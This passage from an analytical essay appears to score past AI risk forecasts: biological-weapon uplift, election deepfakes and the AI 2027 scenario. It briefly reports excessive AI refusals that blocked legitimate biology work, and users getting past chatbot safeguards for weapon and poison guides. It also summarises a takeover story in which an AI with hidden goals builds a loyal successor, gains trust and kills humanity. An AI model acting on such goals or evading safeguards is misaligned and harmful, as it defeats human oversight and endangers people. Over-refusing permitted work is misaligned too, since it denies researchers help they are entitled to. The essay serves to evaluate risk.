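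The best test of this objection was a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together represented the skills needed to make a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

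The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted in a survey that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without, or about 21 people in the AI group instead of four. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Those with AI came to think less of it over the weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

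The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. The computer study found a fourfold gain, with a range from 2.63 to 6.87, which starts just above the top of the laboratory range. The two studies measured different things, but both used models from about the same time, and AI helped novices less in the laboratory than on the computer tasks.

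That supports the critics, and the trial was easier than reality in one respect, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. But the novices had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never showed a model a picture of their work. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have some scientific training. Most importantly, it ended a year before the end of the period covered by Amodei's warning.

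### How the companies rate their own models

For that last year, the evidence is mainly the companies' judgements. Anthropic switched on stronger protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It called this a "precautionary decision", prompted by the model's improved scores rather than proof that the model was dangerous.

Five weeks after the forecast period ended, Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for its newest models that Claude Mythos 5.1 could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. It thought, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. MCNAIR noted in its *Review of the CB Risk Determination* that Anthropic already treated several of its models as able to give this kind of help with known weapons.

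OpenAI flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with little education create biological hazards, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn, although staff had kept finding problematic answers after the release.

These ratings deserve some weight, because the companies can test their models without the safeguards. But Anthropic is in effect judging its own chief executive's forecast, and a high rating can make a product sound powerful as well as dangerous. MCNAIR asked for independent assessments. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that it was uncomfortable for companies to decide for society what is safe.

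Amodei was partly right about what models would be able to do. They became able to provide knowledge that only specialists had, roughly when he said they might. But "all the missing pieces" is a high standard, and neither the laboratory trial nor Anthropic's own rating shows that models have met it. Meaningful help for someone with basic training is a lower standard. The evidence since 2023 should have made the forecast more credible to readers who dismissed it then, and less credible to those who took it to mean that any determined amateur could soon make a weapon.

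### No known attack

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a large biological attack in which AI gave significant help. But according to The Decoder, hundreds of ChatGPT users have asked how to build biological weapons or make poisons since summer 2025. Other would-be attackers have apparently used chatbots to help with more ordinary violence. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the counter-terrorism research centre ICCT, begins with a teenager arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with the help of AI.

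A large attack would be hard to miss, so the limited visibility that weakened OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-2 matters less here. Failed or abandoned plots could still go unnoticed, though. When Anthropic described some worrying cases in September 2026, it said that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its platform for biological weapons.

The absence of an attack would be weak evidence against the warning even if nobody had taken precautions, because very few people want to cause a mass-casualty epidemic. If AI had enabled ten times as many people to cause one, but hardly any of them wanted to, several years without an attack would still be the most likely result.

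### When a warning defeats itself

Precautions make the result even harder to interpret. Amodei's warning was conditional, and the people who heard it, including his own staff, acted on it. Anthropic had already trained Claude 2, its July 2023 model, to be less willing to answer dangerous biological questions. Stronger safeguards followed in 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one underlying model. The public version has strong biology safeguards, while approved biomedical researchers can apply for the less restricted one. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was a similar early precaution.

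The absence of attacks is consistent both with such measures having prevented one and with nobody having been likely to attack anyway, so it doesn't show whether the precautions worked or the risk was small. If the measures did prevent an attack, the warning was self-defeating, in that it looks false because people acted on it.

Bayes' rule shows how much the precautions matter. Let *a* be the chance of an attack during some period if the danger is real and nobody takes precautions. Let *e* be the share of that chance that precautions remove. Compared with a world in which there is no danger, the likelihood ratio for a period without an attack is:

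1 − *a* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose someone starts out 50% sure that the danger is real. After a quiet period, their belief should be as follows.

| Share of the risk that precautions remove | If a real danger meant a 10% chance of attack | If a real danger meant a 50% chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 33% |
| Half | 49% | 43% |
| Nine-tenths | 50% | 49% |

If precautions are effective, the absence of a catastrophe does almost nothing to discredit a bold forecast, which is why critics distrust this defense. It would excuse a false forecast just as well, so it needs evidence other than the absence of a catastrophe.

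Somebody who is unsure how well the precautions work cannot simply choose the bottom row. Under the bolder forecast, if the precautions are equally likely to remove nine-tenths of the risk or none of it, a quiet period should lower the probability that the danger is real from 50% to 42%. If the danger is real, the probability that the precautions remove nine-tenths of the risk rises from 50% to 66%. A quiet period is thus some evidence that the danger was not real, and some evidence that it was real but the precautions worked. It is evidence against the third possibility, that the danger was real and the precautions useless.

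The excuse that safeguards prevented the predicted disaster is unusually well documented in one respect. Amodei's own company, Anthropic, built safeguards against the danger he described. It remains in doubt whether there would have been an attack without them.

### Little credit for a disaster averted

In a 2025 essay about policy based on a belief that AI could end the world, Clark described what this doubt means for the people who have to act. He imagines a senior official already worried about a land war in Europe, rising prices and terrorist plots. An earnest young expert tells the official that something like a god is coming in two years, that its makers are playing Russian roulette with civilisation, and that the official must do something.

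If the official does everything possible, despite great political harm to themselves, and it works, the catastrophe does not happen, or happens later. Most people never knew about the danger, and only a minority of those who did believed in it. The official becomes known for having done something, but it is "very hard to know" whether it was a good thing. Even the young expert is dissatisfied, and explains that the official has only gained some time.

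Clark is right that this gives officials a poor incentive to prevent disasters. The same uncertainty also protects officials and companies whose precautions achieve nothing, since they too can point to the disaster that didn't happen. The drawbacks of precautions are easy to see. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. So by Anthropic's own later judgement, most of the earlier blocks had been unnecessary. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's executives similarly told staff that models shouldn't refuse so often that they got in the way of health researchers.

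### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The most obvious evidence for the defenders to look for is a blocked attempt, ideally one in which a safeguard stopped someone who clearly meant to cause mass harm and who then failed without the model's help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents five cases of research that could support biological weapons, but none fits that description. The users were working scientists, and the company does not assert that they intended harm. It says the cases are not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats" with help from its models.

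The cases are better evidence of how well the safeguards work. After Claude refused one group's requests, the group arranged to send them to other, more permissive models, and it regained access to Claude within days of a ban. Another researcher could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, which the company thinks provided mainly clerical assistance. Some of the other work passed through largely unhindered, because the filters target known weapons and legitimate medicine uses much of the same knowledge. The safeguards evidently reduce the help some people get, but they do not stop a determined team from looking elsewhere.

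Cases where the safeguards failed are just as informative, because precautions can't explain the lack of an attack there. In the computer study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Some of the ChatGPT users who asked about weapons and poisons received step-by-step guides that OpenAI's employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. No known attack resulted. This supports the view that the risk was small, at least for people with that amount of help. The support would be stronger if outsiders knew how many of those users were serious. OpenAI suspended their accounts but did not report them to the authorities, so the number may never be known.

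The models in the laboratory trial had no filters, and the novices still gained little. The main reason amateurs weren't using AI to make biological weapons in mid-2025 was therefore probably that the models could not yet guide a beginner well enough through laboratory work, not that safeguards stopped them or that AI could never help them. Because this precondition was unmet, defenders should not credit the safeguards for the absence of attacks in the first two years. Repeating the trial with the models of late 2026, with safeguards for some participants and not for others, would measure both the danger and the value of the precautions far better than another year without an attack could.

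Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can no longer give that assurance about its newest models. It also concedes that no test of a model's abilities can show that anyone would use them to build a weapon.

The most revealing evidence may come from models whose weights anyone can download. Developers can train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can train the refusals away. Amodei warned in 2023 that bad actors might repurpose such models once they became powerful enough. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which tied with Beam on the virology questions, comes from a Chinese company that has usually published its models' weights. If freely available models can give the help that Anthropic now guards against, and several years pass without even a serious attempt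 at an attack, Anthropic's filters won't explain the absence. Police work and suppliers' checks on their customers still might, but people who fear biological misuse should by then be considerably less worried. They should be more worried if such a model supplied the missing expertise for a foiled plot, even if nobody was hurt.

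## Warnings about AI fakes in the 2024 elections

Amodei's warning about biology had a deadline, but it also had a condition, which makes it hard to score. The warnings about AI fakes in the 2024 elections had a fixed date, though the predicted harm was far smaller than a catastrophe. People warned that deepfakes, realistic AI-made videos, images or recordings of things that never happened, would mislead voters and perhaps change who won.

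### From "concern" to "tsunami"

Sam Altman's warning was the mildest, and he made no prediction. According to CNN (2023), he told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the use of AI to manipulate voters was among "my areas of greatest concern", because an election was coming and the models were getting better. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity*, published by Senator Hawley's office, shows that Altman was answering a question about models that could help organisations fine-tune their appeals to voters, not about fake videos.

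In June 2023 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that "the 2024 elections are going to be a mess", according to Fox Business' *Ex-Google CEO says 2024 elections 'will be a mess'*. He blamed social media companies for not protecting people from AI fakes and for shrinking their safety teams. In Axios' *The 2024 presidential race is the AI election* (2023) he warned that "you can't trust anything that you see or hear". By October he expected fake material to overwhelm elections in India and Europe as well as the United States, as Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023) reported.

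Oren Etzioni had questioned the fanfare around GPT-2 in 2019, but by the end of 2023 he was more frightened. Swenson and Fernando (2023), in *As social media guardrails fade and AI deepfakes go mainstream*, quoted him as expecting "a tsunami of misinformation". He imagined a fake video of President Biden being rushed to hospital, released days before the vote. In the fuller quotation printed by Fortune (2023), he also said "I can't prove that" and hoped he would be proved wrong.

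The most quoted warning came in January 2024 from the World Economic Forum, which ranks global risks every year. In *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), the forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk over the next two years and said they "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies". The ranking is a weak forecast, though people often treat it as one. As IISD's *Misinformation, polarization among top short-term risks* explains, the forum had asked 1,490 experts how severe each risk was, not how likely it was. The top entry also covered all false information, whether or not AI produced it. The forum listed "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" separately, in 29th place over the same two years.

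In a paper published that month, *Controlling bad-actor-artificial intelligence activity at scale across online battlefields*, Johnson, Sear and Illari (2024) of George Washington University gave the most precise date. Extrapolating from earlier cyberattacks and automated attacks, they predicted that bad actors would be using AI every day by mid-2024. The effects could reach election results in more than 50 countries, according to Scientific American (2024). SciTechDaily noted that the researchers called their predictions "necessarily speculative". A quiet year contradicts Schmidt's and Etzioni's forecasts, but not the mid-2024 forecast, which was about bad actors' use of AI and could easily have come true without any harm to an election.

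### What researchers counted afterwards

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued before the elections that the fears were exaggerated. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in December 2024, they tested this claim against all 78 cases that WIRED magazine had collected from that year's elections around the world. For each case, they examined whether somebody meant to deceive and how much the same fake would have cost to make without AI.

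Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a copy of his own voice, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Each of the other 39 would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make by older means, such as hiring an actor or a video editor. Kapoor and Narayanan also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, in which "cheap fakes" made without AI were seven times as common as AI fakes in the American campaign.

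Schmidt and Etzioni feared a large volume of fakes, so the low cost of each one is only partly reassuring. At a few hundred dollars each, one video is cheap, but ten thousand would cost millions. That volume never appeared in WIRED's collection, however. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that the collection might have gaps, but pointed out that a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which started earlier, had only 133 entries.

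The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, monitored elections as they happened. By May 2024 it had found signs of AI interference in only 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, according to TechInformed. That summer, its researchers confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes them as finding "far higher" but "still relatively moderate" volumes of such content in the American campaign.

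Samuel Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that there was no conclusive evidence that AI fakes had meaningfully affected any 2024 election result. He gave two reasons in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*. There was little misleading AI content compared with, say, false statements by politicians, and the people who consumed it mostly agreed with it already.

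Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during major elections, including those in the United States, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Brazil and the European Union. Meta had an obvious interest in a low number, and fact-checkers can only label the AI fakes they recognise. The seven-to-one ratio of cheap fakes to AI fakes in the United States would give AI a much larger share, one in eight, of a narrower category, but AI would still be a minor source.

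### Why this quiet year counts for so much

Most of the usual excuses for an uneventful period don't apply here. The elections are over, and the tools for making fakes existed and were cheap. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician in New Orleans needed 20 minutes and $1 to make the best-known fake of the year, a phone message in which Biden's cloned voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote. Dozens of countries voted, and journalists, academics, governments and platforms were all looking for fakes. In the European Parliament elections, where officials had been especially worried, monitors "did not detect any major disinformation incident", according to Brussels Signal's *No evidence of major disinformation incidents during EU elections, Commission admits* (2024).

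Suppose a warner gave a 60% chance to AI fakes seriously disrupting an election somewhere in 2024, and a sceptic gave 10%. The warner thought a year without serious disruption had a 40% chance, and the sceptic thought it had a 90% chance. The likelihood ratio is:

0.90 ÷ 0.40 = 2.25

The quiet year therefore favours the sceptic's forecast by 2.25 to 1. Someone who initially gave the two forecasts even odds of being the better one should now give the sceptic's a 69% chance. A serious disruption would have favoured the warner's forecast by 6 to 1, so the sceptic's could also have lost credibility.

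The result depends on how confidently a warning was stated. None of the people quoted above gave a number, so the readings in this table are only illustrations.

| How a reader takes the warning | Chance of serious disruption | Ratio in the sceptic's favour | Sceptic's chance, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "May" disrupt | 20% | 1.1 to 1 | 53% |
| More likely than not | 60% | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
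| "Going to be a mess" | 90% | 9 to 1 | 90% |

The forum's "may" loses almost nothing, while Schmidt's flat prediction loses a great deal. Altman's expression of concern can't be scored at all.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how many elections passed without disruption. If 50 countries vote and the risk is the same and independent in each, a 60% chance of disruption in at least one country means a 1.8% chance in any given country, and the sceptic's 10% means 0.2%. One election without disruption would then favour the sceptic's estimate by only 1.02 to 1, compared with 2.25 to 1 for all fifty. A critic who cites only the American election is using a small part of the evidence.

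Romania's presidential election could change the calculation. In December 2024 the country's constitutional court annulled the first round after intelligence reports of a covert campaign on TikTok. This was serious disruption, and it supports the World Economic Forum's warning, which covered all misinformation. But the reports mainly described coordinated accounts and paid influencers, not faked recordings. For anyone who still counts it as a case of AI fakes, the 6 to 1 ratio applies in the warner's favour.

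### Harm too diffuse to measure

Defenders of the warnings can say that the fakes did gradual damage that no count of viral videos would reveal. This argument has some merit. In one survey, 48% of American respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate, according to Gilbert + Tobin. A political scientist told PolitiFact that deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties. A shift of half a percentage point in the vote would not have shown up in any of the counts above.

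But people are poor judges of what influenced them, and the Turing Institute's own tracking of three of the most prominent American deepfakes suggests a smaller effect. The ten most influential accounts that shared a parody video of Kamala Harris all belonged to well-known right-leaning figures, with no sign of bots among them, and the video peaked after Elon Musk reposted it. The researchers thought such videos were more likely to harden existing opinions than to win over many undecided voters.

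The calculation can include the chance that observers missed a serious disruption, as with GPT-2. If they had only an even chance of noticing one, the warner would have put the probability of hearing of none at 0.70, and the sceptic at 0.95. The ratio of the sceptic's probability to the warner's falls from 2.25 to about 1.4. This allowance is generous, since it is hard to see how a tsunami could go unnoticed half the time. Poor visibility is a much better defence of the claim that fakes slowly make politics nastier, which is plausible but is not what Schmidt and Etzioni predicted.

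### Filters, fines and reputations

Meta credits its own precautions, at least in part. Clegg wrote that existing policies had "proved sufficient to reduce the risk". He also wrote that in the month before the American election, Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Biden and the presidential and vice-presidential candidates. In February 2024, dozens of companies had also signed an agreement to combat deceptive election content.

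The refusals are evidence that a filter was working, but they don't show how many of those users wanted to deceive anyone or how many went to another image generator. Schmidt expected a mess because the platforms' defences were weak, so it would be odd to credit those same defences afterwards for preventing one. Swenson and Fernando reported that X, Meta and YouTube had together removed 17 policies against hate and misinformation before the election year.

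Platforms with weaker filters are more informative. Clegg says that influence operations moved much of their activity to platforms with fewer safeguards, and that fictitious videos about the American election, which US intelligence linked to Russia, appeared on X and Telegram. Fakes on these platforms did not seriously disrupt the election either. Some propagandists seem to have found AI disappointing. According to the Atlantic Council (2024), Microsoft's analysts observed in August 2024 that nearly all the groups they tracked had tried using AI, but that many had returned to simple edits and false captions.

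Ordinary law and the fear of embarrassment are more convincing as precautions. The consultant who commissioned the Biden call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the stunt. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote a candidate, because deception could bring legal trouble or damage their reputations. This is partly at odds with Kapoor and Narayanan, who put more weight on the difficulty of getting misinformation to people who don't already want it. If the law deterred people, the warnings still deserve little credit, because most of that law already existed when they were issued.

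### Genuine footage dismissed as fake

Deepfakes can also do harm by giving people an excuse to disbelieve what is real. For example, a politician caught on tape can claim that the recording was made with AI. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that this danger is real, though they are sceptical of almost all the other warnings.

Documented cases support this defence. When Biden announced on television that he was leaving the presidential race, some people claimed the address was fake, citing the colour of his skin. In Britain, rumours spread that a parliamentary candidate did not exist, because his profile picture looked as if AI software had edited it. The candidate was real, and he received abuse online. Stockwell also reports that some voters were unsure whether the election material they saw was authentic.

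Schmidt's remark about not trusting anything was partly right, but the incidents were few and fell far short of a general collapse of trust. Stockwell blames the British case partly on exaggerated talk about AI and elections, so the people issuing the warnings may have contributed a little to the suspicion they feared.

### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Defenders of the warnings could still say that 2024 was too early. More than 100 national elections were due in 2025. In *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, Stockwell (2025) describes a worsening problem, with financial scams, attempts to keep voters at home, and more sophisticated fakes that were harder to debunk.

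The American midterms of November 2026 were a much harder test. By October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-made advertisements. More than $137 million had been spent on them, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Most of the advertisements were Republican, according to Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026). One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". The predicted flood of AI content had come two years late, and much of it came from American campaigns rather than foreign agents or anonymous trolls.

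The Republicans then lost heavily. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, noted that James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents deepfaked most, won the Senate race in Texas. Talarico might have won by more without the advertisements, but it is hard to believe they had a large effect. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology, which is reasonable but could be said after any election.

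Filters are an even less likely explanation in 2026 than in 2024. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) reports that no federal law regulated AI in political advertising, and that in tests before the vote several chatbots produced realistic pictures of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a covert Iranian operation, detected by OpenAI, that tried to place almost 100 invented news stories in small and medium-sized outlets under the names of seven imaginary reporters. Legitimate outlets published some of them. Someone who gave serious disruption a 60% chance in 2024 should give it a much lower chance for the next election, but not zero, because the fakes are still getting better and fewer people check for them in a close local race.

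## AI 2027, GPT-5 and the claim that the pessimists were refuted

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and a few other forecasters, is a story about the near future in which AI takes over the world and then wipes out humanity. It dates its steps by month, while people who feared election fakes gave only a year. Critics can therefore check it long before the story's end, which they could not do with the pause letter or the extinction statement.

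Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who has the best record on RAND's forecasting leaderboard, wrote the AI 2027 scenario with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Scott Alexander, who had defended repeated warnings with his story of the experimental drug, rewrote it in a livelier style.

### The story and its dates

The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its AI systems to help build the next.

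| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, are impressive but unreliable |
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 50% faster |
| Late 2026 | AI starts to take jobs, and junior programmers struggle to find work |
| March 2027 | An AI system codes better than any human |
| August 2027 | An AI system does every part of AI research better than any human |
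| December 2027 | Superintelligence: AI far surpasses the best humans at every mental task |
| Mid-2030 | AI kills everyone |

In AI 2027, OpenBrain trains a system called Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and can reward honesty only where somebody can check the answer, so Agent-4 ends up with goals its makers never intended. Safety researchers notice signs of this, and a whistleblower tells the press. But a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the system. Agent-4 then builds a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and the successor wins officials' trust by being extremely useful. By the end of 2027, humans have probably lost their last chance to stay in control. Two and a half years later, when people are in the way of further factories, AI kills them with biological weapons. In an alternative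 ending, the committee slows down and humans keep control.

Kokotajlo and colleagues called the AI 2027 scenario their best guess, but they did not expect events to follow its timetable. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. They also thought the leap from an AI research engineer to superintelligence could be up to five times slower or faster than in the scenario. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's dates had been close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, and he accepted that adding detail makes a story less likely to come true.

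The most likely year in a forecast (the mode) can be earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that some milestone comes in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and leaves 45% for later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is in 2029, and the forecaster thinks it 70% likely that 2027 will end without the milestone. Reaching 2028 without it would therefore not refute the forecast. Still, readers could understandably take the title "AI 2027" for a prediction, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website to clear up the misunderstanding.

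### Calm before the end

Very little goes wrong in the story before 2030. At the end of 2027, people remember old warnings about AI-made bioweapons, disinformation and stock-market crashes. None of these has happened, so they ignore the people who are still worried. In 2028 the safety researchers are "the butt of jokes", and some admit they were wrong. Diseases and poverty disappear, and trust in AI grows with every week without treachery.

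Critics may find this infuriating, since their best argument appears in the plot as a mistake, but it is legitimate by Bayes' rule. If this story were true, *F(t)* would stay at zero until the middle of 2030, so the absence of a catastrophe before then has a likelihood ratio of one. Kokotajlo and colleagues deny that calm is a sign of safety, but they don't make Earl Warren's error of treating it as a sign of danger.

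AI 2027 also risks being proved wrong in a way that Warren did not. If 2030 arrives without superintelligence or vast robot factories, its story will be false even though nobody has died. Until then, we can test it by checking for the steps that should come first.

### What David Sacks declared wrong

OpenAI released GPT-5 four months after AI 2027 appeared, and it was poorly received. According to Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, the view that an AI slowdown was inevitable became popular and was likely to make policymakers feel less urgency. On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", as reported in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post with approval in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Cowen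 was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it counted against extreme scenarios, both destructive and utopian.

Sacks argued that the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others far behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He thought the opposite was happening and gave several reasons, which can be compared with *AI 2027*.

| What Sacks saw in August 2025 | The story up to the end of 2026 | The story in 2027 |
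|---|---|---|
| The best models have similar scores | Rivals are three to nine months behind | OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself and pulls ahead |
| Companies keep overtaking one another | Rivals seem to be catching up until late 2026 | American rivals are about six months behind in July |
| Models are becoming specialised | OpenBrain's model is good at many things and best at AI research | One system surpasses humans at everything |
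| Open models offer most of the ability at a fraction of the cost | A model anyone can download matches OpenBrain's public model of 2025 | The most capable models are secret |
| Models need prompting and checking, so fears for jobs are overhyped | Agents need careful management, and some jobs go | Companies almost stop hiring programmers |

Sacks described the state of the industry fairly well, but nearly everything he described also happens in AI 2027. He was right that companies could not keep leapfrogging one another after a rapid take-off. But AI 2027 put the take-off in 2027, so its absence in 2025 was no evidence against the scenario. That absence did count against anyone who expected a single lab to have raced ahead by then, but Sacks named no one who had. He added that the situation "could change".

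His remarks about jobs have held up best, and his claim that models need heavy prompting and repeated checking has held up worst. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert around 12 hours. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, but even 5 hours is most of a working day.

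### Thresholds that models have passed

The claim that events had discredited the pessimists predates Sacks. In Techdirt's *2024*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt described an "AI panic" that had peaked that year and then collapsed. One of the officials who drafted the EU's AI Act had come to regret how broad it was, and California's governor had vetoed a safety bill, SB-1047. These political events don't show whether the danger is real, because a frightened legislature can pass a bad law about a real danger.

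Weiss-Blatt's list of thresholds is better evidence. The Center for AI Safety had proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10²³ operations. Connor Leahy suggested a cap at 10²⁴, and the Future of Life Institute wanted strict regulation from 10²⁵. Jeffrey Ladish, another campaigner, wanted the government to prevent the release of a model like Llama 2. Meta had trained Llama 2 with more than 10²³ operations, and anyone can now download it. Rohit Krishnan, a venture capitalist, commented that the threshold was always "just a bit higher than where we are today".

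After GPT-5's release, Krishnan argued in Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* that the years without a catastrophe count against the earlier warnings. By then, companies had trained models using more than 10²⁶ operations. ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others had released models above 10²⁵, many with little safety training, and no wave of hacking had followed. Krishnan believes engineers make a technology safe while they build it, because otherwise nobody would use it.

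Weiss-Blatt overstates the case by writing that all these proposals predicted doom above their thresholds. A rule that applies above a certain size doesn't predict that every larger model will cause disaster, just as a speed limit doesn't predict that every faster car will crash. But stopping Llama 2 would have made sense only if its dangers outweighed its uses. Nobody could take the model back once the public had it, so its maker's precautions can't explain why nothing terrible followed. As with GPT-2, that is strong evidence that this particular model was not very dangerous. It is much weaker evidence about a system that can do AI research on its own, which none of these models could do.

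### Two ways to complain about false alarms

Casey Mock, who writes a newsletter on technology, made the most sweeping charge, writing that the doomers' forecasts had been "nearly without exception, wrong" because the future they imagined kept failing to arrive. Marcus quotes the remark with approval in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. Mock blames a habit of treating politics as predictable and officials as sensible players of a game. In Mock's account, the doomers spent years worrying about uncontrollable machines and did not consider what Pete Hegseth's Pentagon would do after hearing that AI was the hinge of history. When Anthropic resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones, Hegseth turned to OpenAI.

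This is a fair criticism of *AI 2027*, in which the defence department quietly expands its contracts with the leading company. But to support "nearly without exception", somebody has to list the forecasts and leave out those whose dates have not yet passed.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of language models, fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" in which people have heard so many premature alarms that they take no notice when human-level AI does arrive. He wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and thinks even 10 or 20 years would not be long. He objects to the short timelines, which he says have made AI companies rich and governments covetous.

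Marcus has made forecasts too. In the summer of 2025 he wrote that it "beggars belief" to expect solutions to all the weaknesses of language models, such as hallucination and poor reasoning, within 24 to 36 months. That forecast can't be confirmed until the summer of 2028, but his forecast about mathematics has already failed. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, whose forecast of chaos in the 2024 elections had failed, predicted rapid AI progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of them.

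### How the scenario has scored

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that the quantities they had predicted were changing at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and that most of their descriptive predictions were on schedule. In July, with more data, they raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

Some individual predictions were far off. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on a popular test of programming, and the best model reached 74.5%. AI was speeding up research less than predicted, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated how much it was helping at the start. OpenAI's valuation grew more slowly than that of its fictional counterpart in the scenario, though its revenue grew slightly faster, to about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The forecasters also admitted to an error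 in a graph they had published. The length of coding tasks that AI could handle was growing at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104% of the pace their model had implied.

When the AI 2027 forecasters graded their own predictions in February, they chose the less flattering of two methods, which put progress at 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%. At the 65% pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

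### Dates that moved out and then back

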